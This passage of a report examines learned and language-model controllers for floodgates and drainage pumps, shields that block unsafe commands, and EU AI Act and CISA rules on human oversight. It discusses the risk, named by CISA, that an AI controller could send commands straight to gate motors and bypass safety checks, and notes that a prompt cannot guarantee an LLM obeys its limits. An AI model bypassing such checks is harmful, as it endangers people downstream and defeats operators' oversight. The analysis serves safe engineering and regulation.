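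The high-water period gives better evidence for planning ahead. If the wind is strong enough, the baseline lets seawater in until the fjord reaches 0.25 metres. This leaves no room for stream water when a high sea prevents drainage, and in this period the level rose to 0.27 metres. The learned controller kept the peak to 0.17 metres because it had learned from the coming sea levels. An operator who read the forecast might have done the same.

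The forecast in the experiment was far better than a real one. During learning, the researchers added a random error of at most half a centimetre to the recorded sea level and at most half a metre per second to the wind. They then tested each controller on the same three days with no added error. Mooyaart and colleagues assume a typical sea-level error for Rotterdam that is 40 times the largest one used here. The experiment also left out the relearning every six hours, which is how the system would correct a bad forecast.

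The model treats the fjord's surface as flat, although strong wind can make water levels in different places differ by 70 centimetres, nearly three times the height of the safe range. A controller that keeps the simulated level within millimetres of its target could therefore flood one end of the real fjord while the other is too low. Kristjansen and colleagues plan to model the level in different areas and to track salinity, which matters for wildlife.

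### Adding a shield

The researchers also want to add a shield that blocks unsafe commands. Instead of penalizing the controller for letting the fjord leave its safe range, the shield would prevent it from doing so, at least within the model. The shield can also stay the same while the learned controller changes, so engineers could check it once instead of checking a new decision tree every six hours.

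*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the method, uses the example of a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Its inflow switch must also stay in one position for at least three steps. The shield took less than a second to build. Learning programs found the best way to run the tank with or without it, but they learned significantly faster with it because it kept them from trying dangerous actions.

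The software behind the Ringkøbing controller, Uppaal Stratego, can already work this way. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) describes two steps. The program first treats the problem as a game against an opponent and ignores how likely each event is, so a safe strategy has to work against every move possible in the model. It then learns the best-performing strategy among the safe ones. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a newer tool that builds compact shields automatically.

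A shield for the fjord would have to leave room for stream water that cannot drain while the sea is higher. If the sea stays above the fjord for 36 hours in January, average inflow from the streams adds 3.8 centimetres, so the shield must stop the controller from letting in seawater once the fjord reaches about 21 centimetres. If heavy rain doubles the inflow, the limit has to be about 17 centimetres, and a shield that relied on the monthly average would allow the controller to let in too much seawater.

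There may also be no safe action left. With the gates closed, the January inflow would fill the entire safe range in less than ten days, and a storm would fill it sooner. The operators would then have to decide which harm to accept. They would also need a way to switch off the shield in case a faulty gauge caused it to block the right command.

### A language model in charge of drainage pumps

In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a large language model control of seven pumps in a simulation of the sewers of Chaohu, a city in eastern China. Chaohu's sewers carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes, which overflow in heavy rain. The existing control starts each pump when the water in a storage tank reaches a fixed level, often after the rain has begun.

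The new system consists of two language-model agents, programs that can look up information and act on it. The first checks official weather warnings every ten minutes and turns them into estimates of when and how much it will rain. An ordinary controller could not use these written warnings. The second combines those estimates with readings from 13 places in the sewers and written advice from experienced operators, then recommends which pumps to start.

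In ten rain events, the system reduced flooding and sewer overflow by 69 to 91% compared with the existing control. Model-predictive control reduced them by 79 to 95%, but it was given perfect rain forecasts and the water level everywhere. It also took more than 1,000 seconds to make each decision, although a decision was due every 600 seconds. Three of the ten events came from the same storm in June 2015, so the events were not fully independent.

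Emptying the tanks before the rain can explain only a small part of the improvement. The two tanks together hold about 6,700 cubic metres, while in the largest event the system prevented 143,500 cubic metres of flooding and overflow. Most of that reduction must have come from pumping harder during the storm or from extra room in the pipes. A simple rule that starts the pumps whenever the weather service issues a warning might achieve much of the same reduction, but the researchers did not test one.

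#### The safeguards

Tian and colleagues limit the system in several ways:

- It leaves the existing control in place until an hour before the expected rain.
- After that, it checks the rainfall and the water in the tanks before changing anything, and otherwise keeps the existing control.
- It may switch pumps on but may not switch off a pump that is already running.
- It reuses its last recommendation until new information arrives, so that the pumps do not keep starting and stopping.
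- It has to give a reason for each change.

No person approves the commands, so this is automatic control. The written reasons could help someone review a decision later, but nobody has to read them before a pump starts.

The ban on switching pumps off is in the published prompts, the language model's written instructions, but a prompt cannot guarantee that the model will follow it. A very simple shield could enforce the ban, using ordinary software to compare the seven old settings with the seven new ones before sending a command. Some of the instructions also conflict. The model must leave the stormwater pumps unchanged under one instruction, but may consider starting them in an emergency under the next.

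Keeping every pump running is not always safe either, because the water has to go somewhere. A system that can only add pumping could not have held water back as the water boards did during the IJmuiden incident.

Replacing words in the prompts with synonyms also changed the amount of flooding and overflow. With the least sensitive of four language models, the standard deviation was 4.8% of the average. An employee who rewords a prompt to make it clearer may therefore change how the pumps run, and should test the new version as carefully as a change to the control software.

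#### What produced the improvement?

The supplementary material raises doubts about how much the language model contributed. The article describes the existing control as fixed water-level rules, but the prompts include instructions to correct pump settings from another learned controller. If that controller was running during the tests, it may account for part of the improvement.

A sample log for the first rain event also lists all 1,069 timing checks as "too early". This means the language model's advice should never have reached the pumps, yet the article reports a 75% reduction for the event. The log may come from a different run. Repeating the test with the language model switched off would show whether its advice contributed to the reduction.

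### Schedules for people to carry out

In *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems*, Shi (2025) proposed a way for people to carry out a learned controller's commands by hand. Shi trained the controller, called FIDLAR, to plan gate and pump operations for part of the coastal river system around Miami. An earlier paper, *FIDLAR* (2024), had introduced the control method.

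FIDLAR has two neural networks. The Manager produces an hourly schedule of gate and pump settings for the next 24 hours, and the Evaluator, trained on past records, predicts the water levels that would result. Training adjusts the Manager's schedules to reduce two penalties, one for water above 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) and one for water below zero. Letting the level fall below zero would waste water needed for irrigation and shipping. The Manager cannot simply copy past operators' schedules, because some of them ended in floods.

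In a test on roughly the last two years of a 2010–2020 dataset, water at the main location was above the upper limit for 96 hours under the historical schedules and 22 hours under FIDLAR's. The time below the lower limit fell from 1,346 hours to 299. FIDLAR needed about five seconds to plan the whole test period, while Shi estimated that a conventional search method would need 30 hours.

Shi estimates that people take around six hours to adjust the gates, so they cannot follow such a schedule hour by hour. He suggests holding each gate for six hours at a setting that gives the same total opening over that period as the schedule. He did not test this or try FIDLAR on real gates.

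The same total opening can release much less water when it is averaged over time. Suppose FIDLAR opens a gate by 3 metres for two hours around low tide and closes it for the other four. The average is 1 metre for six hours. If the sea is below the canal only during those two hours and level with it the rest of the time, a gate held at the average drains a third as much water. If the sea rises above the canal, water flows back inland through the open gate.

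This would be a serious problem near Miami, where Shi found that the best times to release water were around low tide. Low tides in his example came about 11 hours apart, so a gate setting held for six hours would last more than half the time between them. It would be better to include the six-hour limit on gate changes in the software from the start. The software could then find the best schedule that people can carry out and predict the water levels for it.

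### Good forecasts with the wrong gate effects

Shi measured the Manager's success with the same Evaluator used to train it. The Evaluator's water-level forecasts had an average error of only 1.2 centimetres, but a model can forecast water levels well and still be wrong about how moving a gate would change them.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, tested four forecasting models for this weakness. They ran each flood twice in a physical simulator, with the same history but a different gate, pump or rainfall setting afterwards. They then asked the forecaster to predict the difference:

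k = change predicted by the forecaster / change in the simulator

A k of 1 means the forecaster predicts the effect correctly, 0 means it predicts no effect, and a negative value means it predicts a change in the wrong direction. The researchers report the median over many places and times.

In a simulated coastal drainage network, the four forecasting models recovered none of the effect of the gate, the weir or the pump (k = 0.00), although in the simulator these structures changed the average peak by more than a centimetre at 33 to 60% of the points. An operator who used any of these models to check whether opening the gate would help would usually see no difference in the forecast. In a second network, without a sea boundary, the same types of model recovered 57 to 87% of the effect of the valves.

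A third simulation, modelled on Singapore's Marina Barrage, had three groups of gates and seven pumps that followed fixed rules. The table shows the models' forecast accuracy when they were given the future rain, sea level and gate settings, and their estimates of the pumps' effect on the reservoir behind the barrage. An accuracy of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average level.

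| Forecasting model | Accuracy | k for the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.93 | −0.44 to −0.18 |
| Neural network combined with physics | 0.83 | −0.77 to −0.29 |
| Water balance with a learned correction | 0.31 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Water balance only | 0.03 | 0.29 to 0.41 |

The two most accurate models wrongly predicted that running more pumps would raise the water level. This is probably because of the operating rule, which starts the first pump when the reservoir is 10 centimetres above its normal level and the seventh when it is 40 centimetres above. In the training data, more pumps therefore run when the water is higher. A model can use this pattern to forecast the level correctly but still give an operator the wrong answer about what running more pumps would do.

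Comparing forecasts with past floods may not reveal the mistake. Zheng and colleagues tried a check that uses only the kind of data available from a real river, and the most accurate model in the table passed every version of it. They conclude that nobody can verify such effects in real river systems from past records alone, because each flood happens only once.

Moving the gates at random during training helped in some cases. At the simulated barrage, the models then learned the correct direction of the gates' effect when water could drain by gravity. The pumps still followed their rules, however, and two models still got the direction of the pumps' effect wrong. In the coastal network, random movements did not help the models learn the gates' effect. Random movements during a real flood would be too dangerous, so engineers have to run such experiments in a simulator or make small, planned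 changes in calm conditions.

The Ringkøbing controller avoids the worst version of this problem because its model contains a flow formula. In the model, opening a gate while the fjord is higher than the sea always lets water out, even if the formula gets the amount wrong. FIDLAR's Evaluator learned from years of records in which people and rules had moved the gates in response to the water, so it could have learned the same kind of false connection as the models in Singapore's simulated barrage.

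This does not show that FIDLAR's schedules would fail. Shi also used HEC-RAS, a river simulator that calculates flow from physical laws, and could have run the finished schedules through it for independent evidence of whether they lowered the water. HEC-RAS had a larger average forecast error, at 5.3 centimetres, but a run took only 45 minutes.

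## European law and security guidance on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. A floodgate controller is high-risk only if it counts as AI, serves a safety purpose and works in a sector the Act lists. Flood defence is not listed, so the requirement probably does not apply to the European barriers and water boards described so far. Guidance from security agencies and an older engineering standard for safety equipment apply more widely.

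### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 tells the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The people who do this must be able to do five things, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a computer's output
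- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build these safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act does not require a person to approve each command. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera. Supervised automatic control like that at the Maeslant barrier could therefore comply, but a high-risk controller that ran all night with nobody watching probably could not.

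A stop button is harder to design for a floodgate than for most machines, because stopping a gate where it is can let the sea in, as at IJmuiden. A provider would have to work out the safe position for each combination of tide and river flow. Article 14 sets no deadline for an override, but an override may achieve little after the port has closed or the tide has turned. A useful control panel would show the team which interventions are still possible and until when.

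The AI Act requires the provider to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that they resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many sites one person watches and how long shifts last.

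### Is the controller an AI system?

Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how the Commission makes this distinction. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a dispute.

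The closing rule at the Maeslant barrier is almost certainly not AI, because people chose the closing levels. BOS acts without approval, but that alone does not make software AI. The forecast could be AI, depending on the model behind it. The Commission excludes physics-based models that use machine learning only to speed up a calculation, but a surge forecast learned entirely from past data would probably count. Rijkswaterstaat could therefore introduce AI into the barrier without changing the closing rule.

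The learned controller for Ringkøbing Fjord clearly qualifies as an AI system, because the Commission lists reinforcement learning among the techniques that make software AI. An AI system does not have to keep learning after installation, so the controller qualifies even though each of its decision trees stays fixed once the software has produced it.

Model-predictive control (MPC) falls between the two, and the Commission's guidelines could support either classification. They exclude systems that improve or speed up well-established mathematical optimisation, and treat many years of routine use as a sign that software does no more than basic data processing. Noorderzijlvest was using MPC every day by 2015, and engineers wrote the controller's water-balance model, limits and weights.

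However, the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques and give minimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective. An MPC controller minimises a cost function to arrive at pump settings that no engineer wrote down. Read strictly, the exclusion covers software that helps an optimiser, rather than the optimiser itself. In 2026 EU legislators created a code for "AI systems based on search and optimisation", for use in approving the bodies that inspect AI. They evidently expected some optimisers to count as AI, though the code does not identify which.

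Lawyers have not resolved this. *EU AI Act unpacked #23*, by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that such methods count as AI systems only if they go beyond basic optimisation, analyse patterns and adjust their own output. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) is more cautious and says only that optimisation may fall outside the definition. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) complains that the Commission's guidelines do not serve their purpose.

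An ordinary MPC controller with a model written by engineers is probably outside the definition, since it recalculates its plan every hour but never changes how it calculates. Replacing the optimiser with a neural network weakens the case for exclusion. The Commission excludes learned approximations of this kind if they maintain the optimiser's performance. The neural network that Koo, Moradvandi and colleagues tested on reservoirs broke constraints in unfamiliar floods, so it would have difficulty meeting that condition.

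### Is it a safety component?

An AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

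A controller that closes a storm surge barrier meets the first test. MPC at a water board probably does too, because one of its aims is to keep canals from overflowing. Rijnland schedules polder pumps around renewable electricity, which is a different purpose, so that scheduling would meet the test only if a mistake could leave the polders dangerously full.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the definition changed, gave a narrower interpretation. Under the draft, a safety component in critical infrastructure has to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Read literally, this could exclude a controller that closes a barrier to protect the city behind it, because the barrier might survive the storm undamaged with its gates open. The new definition has no such condition,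 and as law it takes precedence over the draft.

The draft is also inconsistent about software that only advises. It gives as a high-risk example a system that looks for anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about critical functions, but says a similar system is not high-risk because a human operator checks the anomalies. The Commission also excludes a forecasting tool whose errors could affect grid stability, on the grounds that the link to harm is indirect. An advisory system like the one in Ningbo could resemble any of these examples.

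The Commission looks at what a system is for, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a person who approves each command. The type of human involvement matters only for a limited exemption, for example if the software does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The law firm McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure. The Commission also assesses parts as one system if they work together, so splitting the software into a forecaster and a planner would not avoid the high-risk class either.

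Under another passage in the draft, the Commission would consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm when deciding if software is a safety component. A water board that added a simple emergency system, like the one at the Eastern Scheldt barrier, might take its AI controller out of the high-risk class. The backup would be an improvement, but the board would then no longer have a legal duty to let people understand and override the AI. To count, the backup would have to do the same job as the software, so local pump control would not qualify as a substitute for MPC before heavy rain.

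### Does "supply of water" include flood defence?

Annex III of the Act lists the sectors in which an AI system can be high-risk. Under critical infrastructure, it lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission calls the list exhaustive and interprets water supply as drinking water and waste water. It also excludes waterways from road traffic. Neither the Act's list nor the Commission's draft mentions storm surge barriers, dikes or the drainage of polders.

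The closest example to automatic flood control is in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an online list of cases. It describes AI that links water-level data to the management of locks "for road traffic (e.g. in flood-risk scenarios)" and treats it as high-risk. However, the example concerns road safety, and a controller that moves the same gates to keep out the sea would not be managing traffic.

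Some flood controllers could still fall under Annex III because their site also does something else:

- A system like the one in Chaohu, if a European city used it, would control pumps in sewers, and waste water is covered. The Commission's examples include software that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water.
- A dam like Wivenhoe supplies drinking water as well as holding back floods. An AI system that sets its releases could be part of the water supply.
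- A dam like Braskereidfoss generates electricity, which is also on the list.

In each case, someone would have to decide whether the gate controller was part of the listed service or only used the same dam. Neither the Act nor the draft gives a rule for deciding this.

In the Commission's interpretation, the operator must also be a "critical entity", an organisation that its government has identified as essential under a separate EU directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same AI system is outside the rules if an organisation without that status uses it. The operator does not have to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity, so residents downstream may have no way to find out whether the dam's software is high-risk.

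| Controller | AI system? | Safety component? | Covered by Annex III? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written closing rule, as at the Maeslant barrier | Almost certainly not | Would qualify if it were AI | No |
| MPC, as at Noorderzijlvest | Disputed, probably not | Probably, for flood control | No, for polder drainage |
| Learned controller, as proposed for Ringkøbing Fjord | Yes | Yes, under the new definition | No, for flood defence |

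The learned controller meets the first two conditions but not the third. Its exclusion is hard to justify by risk, since a faulty sea gate can drown people and a faulty pressure sensor in a water main, one of the Commission's high-risk examples, usually cannot. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can propose new entries, so it could add flood defence without a new act of parliament.

AI can also be high-risk under product law if it serves as a safety component of a machine that needs an independent inspection before sale. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the direct scope of Article 14, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. The supplier of a learned controller for a gate's drive system might have to provide human oversight under those rules, even though Annex III does not mention flood gates.

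### When the rules apply

The European Union postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| New systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

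Other existing systems have to comply only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. This condition is difficult to apply to a controller that relearns every six hours. It makes sense to treat the training method, the weights and the safeguards as the design, and to reassess the system when people change one of them. If every new decision tree counted as a significant change, the operators would need about 1,460 assessments a year.

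The Commission's draft on high-risk systems is not final either. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission could use that version to bring its interpretation into line with the new definition and to state whether flood defence is covered.

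Every organisation that uses an AI system, whatever the system's risk, already has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although since July 2026 it does not have to guarantee that they reach any particular level. If the Danish Coastal Authority introduced the learned controller at Hvide Sande, this duty would cover the gate operators. A short course could satisfy the law without preparing them to take over in a storm.

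### Security guidance for AI in control systems

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, including the Dutch and German cybersecurity agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document advises organisations that use AI in operational technology, which means the computers, sensors and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and gates. The advice is voluntary, but it is not limited to the sectors in Annex III, so it is relevant to a storm surge barrier as well as a waterworks.

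CISA and its partners want organisations to establish first whether they need AI for the task. If they use it, people should have a clear role in the decision process. For a floodgate, that means specifying who can reject a command, on what grounds and by when.

The agencies also advise continuous monitoring. One of the risks they name in the CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* web edition is drift, in which a model gradually stops matching the real process. Weeds can narrow a canal, and pumps wear out. Suppose the pumps in the earlier canal example can discharge only 27 cubic metres per second, while the controller still assumes 30. It starts draining 7,520 seconds before the rain, as before:

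(27 − 5) × 7,520 ≈ 165,000 m³ drained before the rain

(50 − 27) × 4 × 3,600 ≈ 331,000 m³ added during the rain

(331,000 − 165,000) / 2,000,000 ≈ 0.083 m

The canal ends up 8.3 centimetres above target instead of 5. The forecast was right and nothing broke, so no fault alarm would sound. Comparing the pumps' expected and measured discharge every month would reveal the difference in dry weather.

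Testing is harder when the controller keeps changing. At Ringkøbing Fjord, the software could use part of the time left after training to test each new controller on a fixed set of recorded storms. If the new controller failed, the software could keep the previous one. Operators could then examine the failures during the day instead of judging every new controller.

The agencies also list the risk that AI could bypass existing safety processes. BESW, for example, checks that a dock door at the Maeslant barrier is open before the closure continues. If a new controller could send commands straight to the gate motors, it could skip that check. The safest arrangement is for the AI's commands to go through the same checks as an operator's, with no way around them.

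Organisations should be able to keep the process running when they switch the AI off, and staff have to practise with the local controls they would then use.

### The intrusion at Risevatnet

In April 2025, intruders took over the remote controls of a dam at Risevatnet, a lake in western Norway, and fully opened a valve. According to published accounts, about 500 extra litres of water per second flowed out for around four hours, or about 7,200 cubic metres in total, before staff regained control. The river could easily carry the extra water, and nobody was hurt. Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

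The intruders used a control meant for staff to move the valve remotely, so they did not have to defeat any AI. Anyone who can pass as an operator can misuse any remote override in this way, and at a larger dam the same action could release a dangerous surge. An intruder could also use the override to stop a barrier from closing, which would be harder to notice than a gate opening on a calm day.

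Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not cover cybersecurity, but Article 15 requires it for high-risk systems. Basic protections include strong authentication, keeping the controls off the public internet, and an alarm whenever someone moves a gate. Staff at the site also need a way to cut off remote commands and operate the gate themselves. A limit on how fast a gate may open should apply to people's commands as well as the computer's, because the controller cannot distinguish an operator from an intruder who has the operator's password.

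Stronger security can also keep out authorised staff. If a storm has brought down the mobile network, a login that depends on a phone could delay staff as much as the missing key did at Braskereidfoss. Drills should therefore include getting through the security as well as moving the gate, and staff need emergency access that works without power or a connection.

### Demonstrated reliability or a duty to oversee

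IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, long predates the AI Act. It sets four safety integrity levels. For equipment that rarely has to act, the highest level requires less than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and each lower level allows ten times as many failures. The limit for BOS failing to order a closure corresponds to the highest level. Developers have to support a claimed level with failure data, design reviews, tests and, at the higher levels, increasingly rigorous methods such as formal verification.

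Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify an acceptable failure rate for human oversight. A system could satisfy it by giving people good displays and a working stop button, even if they seldom caught a mistake. By contrast, the emergency system at the Eastern Scheldt barrier is meant to close the gates when people do not, so its value depends on doing that reliably. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

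The two approaches conflict most directly over who may stop a closure. Suppose a computer fails to order one necessary closure in 10,000. The team notices half of these failures but wrongly stops one correct closure in 1,000:

0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.00105

The team has made a missed closure about ten times as likely. An engineer working to a reliability target might therefore want to remove the stop button, but Article 14 would not allow its removal from a high-risk system.

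The same people can be indispensable for repairs, which the Maeslant barrier relies on to meet its legal limit. A barrier manager can keep most of this benefit by letting anyone on the team start a repair or halt a gate for a ship, but requiring a second person and a recorded reason to cancel a closure altogether.

IEC 61508 allows a person to be part of a safety system, for example by responding to an alarm, but the engineer must then include that person's errors in the calculation. This requirement is stricter than Article 14's. Drills of the kind proposed for the Maeslant team could supply the figures for those errors.

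Learned controllers fit the standard much less well. An engineer normally assesses one version of the software and repeats the assessment after each change, which is hardly possible if the controller changes every six hours. At every level except the lowest, the standard also advises against using AI to correct faults. One solution is to leave the learned controller out of the reliability claim and apply the standard to the shield, which stays the same. The shield, its gauges and the gate motors would then have to keep the water within safe limits whatever the controller did. The engineer would also have to estimate how often operators might switch off the shield by mistake.
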